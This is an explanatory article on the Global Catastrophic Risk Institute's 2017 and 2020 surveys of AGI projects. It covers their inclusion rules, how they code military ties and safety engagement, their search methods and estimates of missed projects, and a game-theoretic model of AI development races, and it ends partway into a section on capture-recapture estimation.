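# Surveys of organisations developing general AI and of their military and safety ties

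## What surveys of general AI projects are and why they were made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason across a wide range of domains. Narrow AI works within one field or set of tasks. For example, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do little else. A survey of AGI projects tries to list every project working to build AGI. It records facts about each one that bear on public policy, such as its country, its links to any military and what it does about safety.

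The two surveys that tried to cover artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects worldwide both come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to human civilisation. Its executive director, Seth Baum, wrote the first alone. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72 projects in 37 countries. A project is any identifiable effort to build AGI, whether by a whole company (OpenAI), a group inside one (Microsoft Research AI), a university laboratory, or one person with a public code repository.

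### AGI and the terms around it

The definition of AGI is about breadth. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a system can have broad abilities and still be fairly crude, although people usually presume that an AGI would be highly capable. They also distinguish AGI from four other terms.

- **Human-level AI** has intelligence comparable to a human's. It need not think the way humans do. Chess programs search by brute force where people use intuition, and still play at or above the human level.
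- **Superintelligence** significantly exceeds human intelligence. In the usual account it grows out of a "seed AI" that improves itself again and again. The seed would not have to be general, though writers often presume that it would be.
- **Cognitive architecture** is the overall structure of a mind, and in practice the term mostly refers to theoretical or computer models of human and animal cognition. Some of these models cover a single process such as attention. Others are general, and work on those overlaps with work on AGI.
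- **Brain emulation** is a computational version of a biological brain. Baum had treated it as distinct from AGI in earlier work with Anthony Barrett. The 2020 survey counts it as a type of AGI, because an emulation would be a computational entity with general intelligence.

The surveys use the term "AGI" because developers and researchers use it. Human-level AI and superintelligence would be more likely to transform the world, but few projects describe their work in those terms. The 2020 survey includes the ones that do.

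*AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, defines an AGI more strictly, as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, so a broad but mediocre system would not qualify. Because a survey counts what people are trying to build, whether or not they have succeeded, the difference matters mainly in borderline cases, such as an academic group that models general cognition with no plan to match human performance.

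The word "general" has several meanings. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, Wang (2007) distinguishes systems that can solve every problem humans can solve, systems that can solve every computable problem, and systems that can *try* to solve any problem they can represent. Large language models look like the right path only under the human-centred definition, and Wang objects to treating them as synonymous with AGI. GCRI's definition is broad enough to include all these kinds of projects, though the 2020 survey left out deep-learning groups that did not say they were trying to build AGI.

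### The two reports

The 2017 survey is a 99-page working paper dated 12 November. The 2020 survey is a technical report that reuses much of the earlier text and design. GCRI warns that its technical reports have not necessarily been peer reviewed. The Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation funded the 2020 survey with a grant. Twelve people commented on drafts, including Gordon Irlam himself and Ben Goertzel and Marek Rosa, who lead projects that the survey covers. People in the field are well placed to catch factual errors, but their comments do not replace independent review.

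The field hardly grew between 2017 and 2020. The count rose from 45 projects to 72 mainly because the 2020 team searched more widely. When they applied the wider search to 2017 as well, they found 70 projects active in that year.

Both surveys record the same seven attributes of each project:

- the type of institution that hosts it
- whether it publishes its source code
- whether it has military connections
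- the country or countries it works from
- its stated goals for its AGI
- its engagement with AGI safety
- its size

Earlier surveys of the field recorded almost none of this. Fitzgerald and colleagues list eleven, published between 2007 and 2016, all about technical matters: how each system works, how far it has progressed, and how promising its approach looks. They covered noteworthy examples and were not meant to be complete.

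Wang's introduction contains a current, selective list. He includes a project if it clearly aims at AGI, is still very active and has ample publications on its technical details. The publication requirement excludes many recent projects. He uses a single entry, ChatGPT, to represent all large language models because they are similar enough at his level of description. This is a sensible way to teach the main designs, but it would be useless to a regulator, who has to deal with the companies behind those models as separate organisations, each under its own country's laws.

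Baum called the 2017 paper the first survey of active AGI projects in terms of ethics, risk and policy. Everitt and colleagues cited it in the safety literature the following year as a list of projects and their attitudes to ethics and safety.

Searches up to October 2026 found no third edition and no successor of the same scope. Most of the 2020 survey's data was collected between June and September of that year, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so both editions describe the field as it was before the present boom. Later lists are narrower. *Who's Involved?*, by Aguirre, names companies that have explicitly said they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence, either in public or in answer to a 2024 questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. These companies include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which did not exist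 when the 2020 survey closed. Aguirre includes Anthropic even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI.

### Why anyone wanted a list

When the first survey came out, Baum wrote in GCRI's newsletter that he had done it because research on AGI risk, ethics and policy had been largely disconnected from the state of AGI development. Scholars had proposed treaties, research review boards and global surveillance of secret projects, but nobody had systematically counted the projects these measures would apply to.

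Game theory gave a more precise reason to count AI projects. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and an upper limit μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
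3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have settled on the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only adds danger, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = μ/(*en*), the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster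 there is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with more teams or more enmity and falls to zero once μ reaches *en*.

How close the teams are in capability matters when every team can see how good the others are. The strongest team always wins, but it has to be fast enough to deter the second team from cutting corners to catch up. If its lead in capability is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* (or 1, if that is smaller), so halving a small lead halves its safety level.

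The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 1. Because that value is arbitrary, the percentages are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

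More teams usually mean a higher risk of disaster, but adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

A survey can help estimate several terms of this model, though only roughly. The number of projects informs *n*, and their stated goals inform *e*, since projects that want different things from AGI probably mind more about who gets there first. Project size gives some indication of how closely matched the teams are, but Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that it may be a misleading proxy for the capacity to build AGI, which also depends on talent, funding, computing power and whether the technical approach works. Setting *n* to 72 would be a mistake, because the model draws every team's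 capability from the same range, whereas the 2020 list includes projects with a handful of staff and others more than a hundred times as large.

In the model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so a public ranking of who is ahead could make a race more dangerous. GCRI's surveys probably do little harm of this kind, because they record the size of projects rather than their technical progress and use only information that was already public.

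The surveys look for military connections because states, as well as companies, can race to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Carl Shulman, who was concerned that nations would compete to build AGI for "unchallenged economic and military dominance" and that the contest could destabilise international politics. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) describe the assumption behind this worry, which several earlier researchers had defended, that AI able to replace humans in almost every field, including AI research, would greatly speed up technological progress as AIs designed their successors. If that is right, a short lead could become a very large one. Much military research is secret, so a survey of open sources can show that links exist but cannot rule out a hidden programme.

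The location of projects matters for a related reason. The same 2009 paper, Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discusses a dispute over whether regulation could slow AI development. Several authors had called for regulation to gain time for making intelligent machines safe. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, sometimes citing failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The strength of this objection depends partly on how many jurisdictions would have to cooperate. Fitzgerald and colleagues review several proposals, including an international treaty, to stop dangerous work from moving to unregulated countries, and regulation by the United States alone, perhaps as a first step towards a treaty. Regulation by the United States alone looks much better if most projects are American than if they are spread across many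 countries.

The remaining attributes relate to similar disputes. Goertzel had argued for open-source development because large corporations tend to concentrate wealth and influence government policy in their own favour. Nick Bostrom had replied, in effect, that open code gives every competitor the same starting point and so makes the race closer. Data on institutions and source code show how much of the field each argument applies to, but cannot settle who is right.

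### How text becomes a category

Both surveys are based on text from papers, project websites and press articles. Counting anything required sorting that text into categories by written rules, a procedure social scientists call coding.

The 2020 survey classifies a project's military connections as "yes", "no" or "unspecified". Coders record "yes" for a university laboratory that thanks a military research agency for funding in a paper, even if the money paid for basic research with no intended military use. They record "no" for a start-up that states on its website that it does not work with militaries. They record "unspecified" for a large company that has published nothing either way, because public sources do not allow a judgement. Counting unspecified cases as "no" would make the field look more civilian than the evidence supports.

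Stated goals and engagement on safety also have an "unspecified" category. The 2017 survey had one for size too, but the 2020 survey dropped it on the grounds that a coder can always make some estimate.

Some coding decisions are obvious, such as classing the University of Southern California as an academic institution in the United States, but Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that others depend on who reads the material. They began with categories from earlier literature, revised them while reading, and changed a small number of the 2017 codings on reflection. They ask readers to treat the results as "one take on AGI R&D". Their appendices explain the judgements for each project and cite the evidence, so anyone who doubts a category can check the material and recode it.

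## Deciding which projects count

Researchers must decide which projects to include in a survey before they can record each project's country or military ties. Ben Goertzel has described the AGI community as a "fuzzy set", and Fitzgerald and colleagues agree. They counted 72 projects, but other defensible boundaries would have given a noticeably different number.

### The 2020 rule

A candidate had to meet these conditions:

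1. It calls itself an AGI project, or it does research and development on something that people regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence.
2. If it works only with deep learning or related techniques, it says explicitly that it is trying to build AGI. (Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on data.)
3. It has shown some visible update within a three-year window, which for the 2020 list ran from 2018 to 2020.

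A paper, a blog post or a change to a website is enough to meet the activity condition, even if it shows no technical progress, because a group might keep its research private. A project counts as "active in 2020" if it was active at any time from 2018 to 2020, even if it has since closed. Uber AI Labs is therefore one of the 72 projects, although Uber shut it down during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The team used publications, old copies of websites in the Internet Archive, and the histories given on those websites to work out when projects were active. If a site went online in 2018 but listed 2016 as the founding year, they counted the project as active in both survey periods (2015–2017 and 2018–2020).

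A three-year window suits university groups, which may publish only occasionally. It suits start-ups less well, since a company can form, run out of money and close within that time.

### Where the other candidates went

Twelve of the 45 projects on Baum's 2017 list had dropped out by 2020. SNePS, a project at the State University of New York at Buffalo, ended when its leaders retired. Microsoft bought Maluuba, a Montréal company, and absorbed it. The 2020 report lists inactive projects in a separate appendix, but only those for which the team had new information that affected the coding. The rest are in an appendix of "other notable projects", so a reader who wants every inactive project has to consult both.

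That second appendix lists 69 excluded projects. Forty were inactive, 29 were not AGI and 15 were not research and development, with some excluded for more than one reason. The team did not try to make the list complete. It is useful mainly because each entry explains why the project was considered and why it was left out, which makes the criteria for inclusion clearer.

Some of the decisions about what to include are fairly clear. Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate the mouse brain, is on the main list because the survey treats brain emulation as a kind of AGI. The BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health is not, because it does basic neuroscience. The team also left out computer chips that imitate the brain, including one from Tsinghua University whose makers hoped to stimulate AGI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible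 AI are absent because they study how to make advanced AI safe and do not build it, so the survey's safety figures cover only projects that are trying to build AGI.

The treatment of companies is harder to defend as a consistent rule:

- Tencent AI Lab is on the main list, although its website did not state an interest in AGI. Tencent had reported that a program which beat top players of a multiplayer video game would ultimately help it towards AGI.
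- Baidu Research is on the main list because it claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues add that AGI no longer seemed to be a significant theme there.
- Salesforce is off the list, although its chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly aspired to build AGI. The team found no AGI research at the company.
- Covariant, a robotics company, is off the list for lack of information, although one of its founders had described a quest to build "general AI for robotics".

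A coder who required evidence of continuing AGI research would drop Baidu and probably Tencent, which would matter a good deal for one of the survey's findings. Five of the 72 projects had their headquarters in China. Without Baidu and Tencent, the remaining three would be two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and He4o, which one programmer had put on the code-sharing website GitHub.

### The 39 that said "AGI" and showed little

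Another 39 candidates described themselves as working on AGI, or on something related to it, but showed little or no sign of doing so. Most were small companies or pieces of software that the team found on GitHub or on Crunchbase, a database of companies. They included a checkers program and a Python date-and-time library, whose authors had tagged them as AGI. Three companies advertised a combination of "cognitive computing" and AGI, for medical treatments, investment and general computing respectively, and none had a working website.

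Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that some of these projects used the term "AGI" to attract attention, for instance from search engines. They found no public evidence of AGI work, but they do not claim that none was going on.

Separating these 39 from the 72 is reasonable, since any group can say it is working on AGI. Accepting every self-description would have raised the total by about 54%, to 111. But the weakest entries on the main list are not much better supported. Astrum, a Canadian company founded in 2019, had said it would help make AGI a reality within a decade. Its founder had since taken a job elsewhere, which may have left it with no full-time employees. The count also gives hobbyists the same weight as big technology companies.

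The sorting contains at least one mistake, since an artificial-life simulator called Project Origin appears among both the 69 notable projects and the 39 self-described ones.

### Leaving out most of deep learning

The condition on deep learning probably shaped the results more than any other part of the rule. The team gave several reasons for it. Too many groups were using deep learning for the team to assess each one. Experts also disagreed about its relevance. Some, such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had argued that deep learning could be extended into AGI, while others, including Gary Marcus and Pei Wang, thought AGI would need other kinds of algorithm. Finally, deep learning would have dominated a survey that included everything, and the main finding would have been that many people work on it.

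The practical reason is good, because two or three researchers reading websites could not have covered the whole of deep learning. The worry about one technique dominating the results is weaker. If that technique accounts for most of the work that might lead to AGI, a list dominated by it is accurate.

The condition also required different evidence for different techniques. Researchers on ACT-R, a long-running project at Carnegie Mellon University, describe it as a theory of human cognition and a framework for simulating that cognition. They did not have to announce that they were building AGI for ACT-R to be on the main list, but a deep-learning group with equally broad ambitions did. Two laboratories could have been running nearly identical experiments, and one could have been listed and the other left out because only the first said on its website that it was building AGI.

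In their discussion of limitations, Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that if AGI could come from deep learning and related techniques, the landscape of AGI projects would look "substantially different" from the one they describe, with major consequences for ethics, risk and policy. They call for research into how likely this is.

Later events have made the warning look well founded. Large language models, which are deep-learning systems, became the main way the biggest developers pursue AGI. This does not settle the scientific dispute, but a survey for policymakers has to follow what organisations are attempting, and the 2020 team mostly left out the area that was central to those attempts.

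The damage was limited because DeepMind and OpenAI had said openly that they were aiming at AGI. Both are on the 2020 list, in the largest size category. The most serious omission was Google Brain, a research group inside Google. The survey team considered it and noted that its researchers had collaborated with DeepMind on AGI, but left it out because it focused mainly on narrow AI. Yet Google Brain researchers had helped invent the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

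Because of this exclusion, the nearly unchanged count from 2017 to 2020 covers only declared AGI projects. The same report describes rapid growth in deep-learning work, so one can infer little from the stable count about how much research was under way that might contribute to AGI.

### Project or company

Google Brain and DeepMind also show a problem with counting projects rather than companies. DeepMind has its own entry, with Google as its lead institution. OpenAI and Microsoft Research AI have separate entries too, although Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The team counted only CommAI, a project within Facebook's AI research division, but counted the whole laboratory at both Baidu and Tencent.

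Merging projects that share a lead institution would only reduce the 2020 total from 72 to 69, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Temple University and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne each had two projects. The choice of unit matters much more for what a survey records about each project. For example, the team did not count Google's defence contracts when coding DeepMind's military ties, because it judged them unrelated to DeepMind. But it did consider CommAI's parent, and coded the project as moderately engaged on safety because Facebook had helped to found the Partnership on AI, an industry body. Either practice could be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the team used for a given entry.

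The best unit to count depends on the question. A regulator usually needs to count companies, because a company can hold a licence or pay a fine. Someone studying a race between developers needs to count the teams that make independent decisions, so a parent company with two rival laboratories may count as two. For a study of technical approaches, the research group is the natural unit.

Mergers also change the count in misleading ways. When Microsoft absorbed Maluuba into its research operation in Montréal, the list had one fewer project, though the work may well have continued under another name.

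The team searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found none, which they thought notable given how much money these companies had. They noted that Apple has a reputation for secrecy and might have been working on AGI without any public sign. The finding reflects only the public evidence in 2020, and parts of it have since become outdated. Amazon set up a team with AGI in its name in 2023, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective.

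### The rule applied to ten later developers

If the 2020 rule were applied to the companies that now dominate AI, the window for a list dated 2026 would run from 2024 to 2026. All ten developers in the table have made some public announcement in that period, so the activity condition excludes none of them. All ten also rely on deep learning, so whether they are included depends on what they say they are building.

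| Developer | Base | Stated aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity (charter, 2018) | In |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | To develop AGI responsibly (statement on AGI safety, 2025) | In |
| xAI | United States | A good AGI that would seek to understand the universe (Elon Musk at its launch, 2023) | In |
| DeepSeek | China | AGI as its destination (founder Liang Wenfeng, 2024) | In |
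| Alibaba | China | AGI as its primary objective (Eddie Wu, 2025) | In |
| Meta | United States | "Personal superintelligence" (Mark Zuckerberg, 2025) | In |
| Microsoft | United States | "Humanist superintelligence" (Mustafa Suleyman, 2025) | In |
| Safe Superintelligence | United States and Israel | A safe superintelligence and nothing else (founding statement, 2024) | In |
| Anthropic | United States | A safe transition through "transformative AI" (mission statement) | Borderline |
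| Mistral AI | France | To put frontier AI in everyone's hands (mission statement) | Out |

The sensible reading of the deep-learning condition includes the three companies that prefer the term "superintelligence", because the survey accepts projects that aim at superintelligence. The most literal reading would exclude them, because the condition mentions only AGI.

Anthropic is harder to classify. Instead of "AGI", Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 about "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. This describes general intelligence, so a coder who goes by meaning would include the company, as Aguirre does, unless the survey requires the term "AGI" itself.

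The 2020 rule works least well for Mistral. The company trains large language models, as most of the others do, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI. The rule therefore probably excludes Mistral, although its models are much closer to OpenAI's than Soar or ACT-R are. Mistral is the only developer in the table from the European Union, so a survey that applied the rule mechanically could give a policymaker in Brussels the impression that Europe had no large developer to regulate.

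Stated aims can also change without any change in the research. If a company replaced "AGI" with "advanced AI" throughout its website, a strict coder would have to remove the company from the next edition. Large AI companies now commonly use the term "AGI", so self-description excludes fewer of the major developers than it would have in 2020. It still excludes the many groups that use deep learning for a specific purpose, which is what the team designed it to do.

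### Lists built on other criteria

An alternative is to ignore what developers say and look at what they have built. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, maintains data on notable models and estimates the computing power that went into training them. For language models, a standard approximation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) that the model uses for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of such pieces, called tokens, in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

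A list could include every developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a threshold that also appears in European Union law. Meta would qualify easily. A developer's attitude to AGI would make no difference, so Mensch's scepticism would not keep Mistral off the list. This is an advantage over the 2020 rule, because a company could not get off the list by changing how it describes its work.

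But the threshold misses efficient developers. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold, yet V3 competed with the leading models of its time. Many companies no longer publish the figures that compute lists depend on, so some entries are estimates. The lists also leave out almost all the academic projects in the 2020 survey, which pursue AGI by methods that need far less computing power. Whether this is a flaw depends on how likely one thinks such a method is to succeed.

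Ranking models by measured capability would include DeepSeek, because the ranking would not take computing power into account. It would work less well for unreleased systems. Safe Superintelligence said when it started that it would sell nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence, so a list based on public test results might leave it out until then, too late to be of much practical use. Capability lists also need a cut-off that rises over time, because a score that marks the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

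A third kind of list starts from companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University runs an Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI activity at several hundred companies through indicators such as research papers, patents and staff. Such data would show substantial AI work at Apple, Intel and Sony, where the 2020 team found no AGI project. They are also organised by parent company, which avoids the problem of separating DeepMind from Google. However, patent counts do not show whether a company is trying to build AGI. A company list also leaves out university laboratories, government institutes and lone programmers, though together these made up a substantial minority of the 72 projects.

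None of these lists can replace a survey of intentions, but they would be a good starting point for one. A new survey could include every developer above some level of compute, capability or AI activity and record what each says about AGI, with "does not claim to be building it" as a separate category. Mistral would then appear on the list with its scepticism noted. The survey would still miss small and obscure projects, which can only be found by searching for them.

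## Finding the projects and estimating how many are missed

Nobody keeps a register of AGI projects, so finding the small and obscure ones takes a lot of searching. GCRI said the 2017 survey took several months of work, but the survey still missed many projects that the wider 2020 search found.

### Where the researchers searched

Baum went through eleven technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar, added projects he already knew, and followed up leads from everything he read. Fitzgerald and colleagues used the same methods, reading the journal issues and proceedings from 2018 to 2020. They added Crunchbase, GitHub and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They also searched LinkedIn, but do not count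 it as a new source.

Searching the journal and the conferences mostly finds academics who see themselves as part of the AGI community. A single event can bring a project to a surveyor's attention. Animats, for example, is a small project that researchers in Sweden, Switzerland and the United States developed for a workshop and the 2017 AGI conference. This kind of search misses any start-up that publishes no papers, even an active one. The technical surveys lean towards established designs and could not help find projects that started after 2016.

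Researchers who follow up leads tend to find projects linked to ones they already know about. ANSNA is a typical case. Its creator, Patrick Hammer, was working with Pei Wang at Temple University, whose own project was already on the list. Baum reported in 2017 that many projects shared staff, parent organisations or joint work, but the projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues added tended to have fewer such ties. Baum's search method probably made the field look more closely connected than it was.

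Online lists depend on the judgement of the people who keep them. Wang's, for example, is selective. Lists also go out of date. The keeper of *AGI*, a list mainly of open-source projects, last updated it in 2009 and now labels it obsolete.

The 2020 list has 39 projects that were not on the 2017 list. Fitzgerald and colleagues found them as follows:

- 14 through Crunchbase
- 11 through GitHub
- 1 through a reader's suggestion
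- 13 through the methods of 2017

All 14 projects found on Crunchbase were private companies, which is unsurprising, since start-ups use the site to attract investors. On GitHub there were five companies and six other projects, most of which had no institution behind them. Three readers, including Marek Rosa, who leads GoodAI, had suggested projects, but this led to only one new entry. Readers of a survey of AGI projects mostly know the same projects as its author, so they may not be much help in finding others.

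The new sources also produced many false hits. The team rejected 39 self-described AGI projects, 31 of which have links to GitHub, compared with 11 GitHub finds that made the main list. About seven of the rejected projects had Crunchbase profiles, compared with 14 that made the list. The real ratios were probably worse, because the team left out candidates it thought not worth documenting. Three of the rejected companies, Jiva.ai, Medsis and Sigmind, mentioned AGI in their Crunchbase profiles but not on their own websites. A surveyor therefore has to check each hit by hand, and the work involved limits how many sources a small team can use.

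### Searching only in English

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English and warn that they were especially likely to miss projects that work in other languages. They still found a few, including He4o, whose author describes it in Chinese, and Binary Neurons Network, which has a Russian website. The team read both through Google Translate. Both projects also have pages on GitHub, where programmers often use English labels even if they work in another language. The Russian project's page includes the terms "AGI" and "Strong AI". The search would probably have missed a laboratory that had no English page and used only *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI.

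The gap is probably smaller for universities than for companies. Academics in most countries publish at least partly in English, but a start-up in Shenzhen or Osaka that sells to local customers has little reason to publish in English.

The search was in English, which makes the figures on countries less reliable. Five mainly English-speaking countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Ireland) lead 43 of the 72 projects, or about 60%. Some of this surely reflects where people were working on AGI, but the search cannot show how much. The counts for countries such as China, Russia and Japan are the most likely to be too low.

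Machine translation has made foreign-language websites easy to read, but a surveyor still has to find them. This means using the right search terms in each language and searching local equivalents of English-language sources, such as Gitee, a Chinese counterpart to GitHub.

### Why the count rose from 45 to 72

Of the 45 projects on the 2017 list, 33 were still active in 2020. With its 2017 methods, the team would have added 13 more, for a total of 46, just one above the 2017 count. This assumes that nobody would have come across the other 26 projects through Google or a conference paper. A few might well have turned up that way, so 46 is probably slightly low.

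Fitzgerald and colleagues also approached the problem from the other direction, by using what they had learned in 2020 to correct the figures for 2017. They compared three sets of projects and classified all of them by the 2020 rules:

- the 45 projects that Baum found in 2017
- every project known by 2020 to have been active in 2017
- every project known by 2020 to be active in 2020

The 2020 survey found 25 projects that had been active in 2017 but were missing from the original list, which raised the 2017 total from 45 to 70. By 2020, 13 of the 70 had stopped (12 from the original list and one of the 25 additions, a small project called BasicAI) and 15 new ones had started, bringing the total to 72. The introduction to the appendix on active projects gives the 2020 total as 70, but this looks like a mistake, since the report's numbered list has 72 entries.

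In the table, the first two columns of figures differ because of better searching, and the next two differ because time passed. The last column divides the first figure by the second to show how much of the known field the 2017 search covered. Some projects have more than one type of institution.

| Kind of project | 2017, as first found | 2017, as corrected | 2020 | Coverage in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
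| All | 45 | 70 | 72 | 64% |
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 | 34% |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 | 95% |
| Source code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 | 78% |
| Small | 13 | 28 | 30 | 46% |
| Small-medium | 12 | 21 | 23 | 57% |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | 13 | 93% |
| Medium-large or large | 6 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The corrected figures show that private companies were already well ahead of universities in 2017. Comparing only the original 2017 list with the 2020 list would wrongly suggest that companies overtook universities in those three years. The number of company projects did rise by seven and the number of academic projects fell by six, but this shift was much smaller than the effect of the search.

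Similarly, 56% of the projects on the original list published code, but only 46% of those on the corrected list did, and the figure was still 46% in 2020. The wider search also lowered the share of projects with military connections, because the team identified no such connections among the 39 new entries.

### What the 2017 search missed

The 2017 search found 45 of at least 70 projects, or about 64%. Baum found all but one of the academic projects but only about a third of those at private companies, as one would expect from a search that relied heavily on journals, conference papers and technical surveys.

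Fifteen of the 25 missing projects were in the smallest category (roughly five full-time staff or fewer), and nine were in the next (roughly five to 15). The only medium-sized one was Graphen, a company founded by a former IBM scientist in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that the new entries may therefore account for only a small part of all AGI research.

How much the gaps matter depends on what the list is for. The 2017 list is almost as useful as the corrected one for identifying large developers that might race each other. It is less useful for drafting an international agreement, because it covers 30 countries rather than 36. The 100% figure for large projects means only that the later search found no additional ones. Neither list would include a large secret programme, whether military or commercial.

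The figure of 64% is also a maximum, because the corrected total of 70 is a lower bound. Of the 45 projects that Baum found while they were running, 12 had stopped by 2020, compared with only one of the 25 found later. Small start-ups are unlikely to last that much longer than university projects. More likely, some short-lived start-ups left too little behind for anyone to find or date, which would suggest that the total of 70 is too low.

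If the missing projects had ended at the same rate as those on the original list, about nine would have stopped in addition to the 24 that survived (24 × 12/33 ≈ 8.7). That would put the 2017 total at about 78 and the coverage at about 58%. The calculation is rough because several of the academic projects ended when their leaders retired or moved, which is weak evidence of how often company projects end. Fitzgerald and colleagues also note that profiles on Crunchbase and GitHub tend to stay online after a project stops, so the true number may be lower than 78.

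### Projects in stealth mode

Some projects were missing in 2017 because they had nothing online to find. Start-ups often spend their first months or years in stealth mode, working without a public presence. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified six projects that had been active in 2017 but whose websites, according to the Internet Archive, went online only after that year:

| Project | Lead country | Founded | Website public |
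|---|---|---|---|
| Mind Simulation | Russia | 2014 | 2020 |
| DeepBrainz | India | 2015 | 2019 |
| Cognitive Science & Solutions | United States | 2015 | 2018 |
| Core AI | Australia | 2017 | 2018 |
| Mindtrace | United Kingdom | 2017 | 2018 |
| Olbrain | India | 2017 | 2018 |

All six were private companies in the two smallest size categories. They may just have been slow to put up a website, as new companies can be, rather than hiding. The dates are also approximate, because the Internet Archive records when it saved a page, which can be some time after the page went up. The team cites a copy of Olbrain's site from 7 January 2018, so the site may have existed for part of 2017. Without these six, the 2017 search found 45 of the 64 known projects that had some public presence, or 70%.

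Hidden projects make the comparison between 2017 and 2020 uneven. The corrected 2017 list includes projects that were hidden then and have since appeared, but the team compiled the 2020 list during 2020 and could not yet make the same correction. The team also could not get suggestions from readers before publishing the report, so it sent a draft to selected colleagues instead.

Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that about six projects active in 2020 were not yet visible. That may be too low, because two of the six from 2017 did not become visible until 2019 or 2020, and others may have surfaced after the search ended or closed without ever surfacing. Adding six to the 2020 total gives 78, about 11% more than in 2017 if the earlier total was really 70. But allowing for short-lived projects also raises the 2017 total to about 78. The two corrections roughly cancel, so the number of declared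 AGI projects still seems to have hardly changed. Neither correction is precise, however, and a real rise or fall of five or ten projects could easily go unnoticed.

Companies can also be secretive about their work without hiding that they exist. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company, was in stealth mode in 2020 but had a website and gave interviews, so the team had no trouble listing it.

More recent cases suggest that hidden projects are no longer always small. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024. When the company launched publicly in March 2025, it had already raised $130 million and said it aimed to build superintelligent systems. A surveyor who relied on company websites in late 2024 could easily have missed it.

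Project Prometheus was even larger. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Jeff Bezos was helping to run this new AI company, which had $6.2 billion in funding and nearly 100 employees. The company had made no public announcement. It reportedly focused on engineering and manufacturing, so it might not have met the 2020 survey's definition of an AGI project. If it had, its staff alone would probably have put it in the largest size category.

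A new survey would therefore need sources that do not depend on a company's own publicity, such as press reports about researchers leaving large laboratories. Another possible source is Form D, a public notice that companies usually have to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission when they raise money privately. It gives the company's name and the amount raised, but little about its work, so a surveyor would still need other evidence that the company was building AGI.

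### Estimating what every search missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. They base the estimate on the proportion of marked fish in the second batch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists, as long as two people compile them independently.

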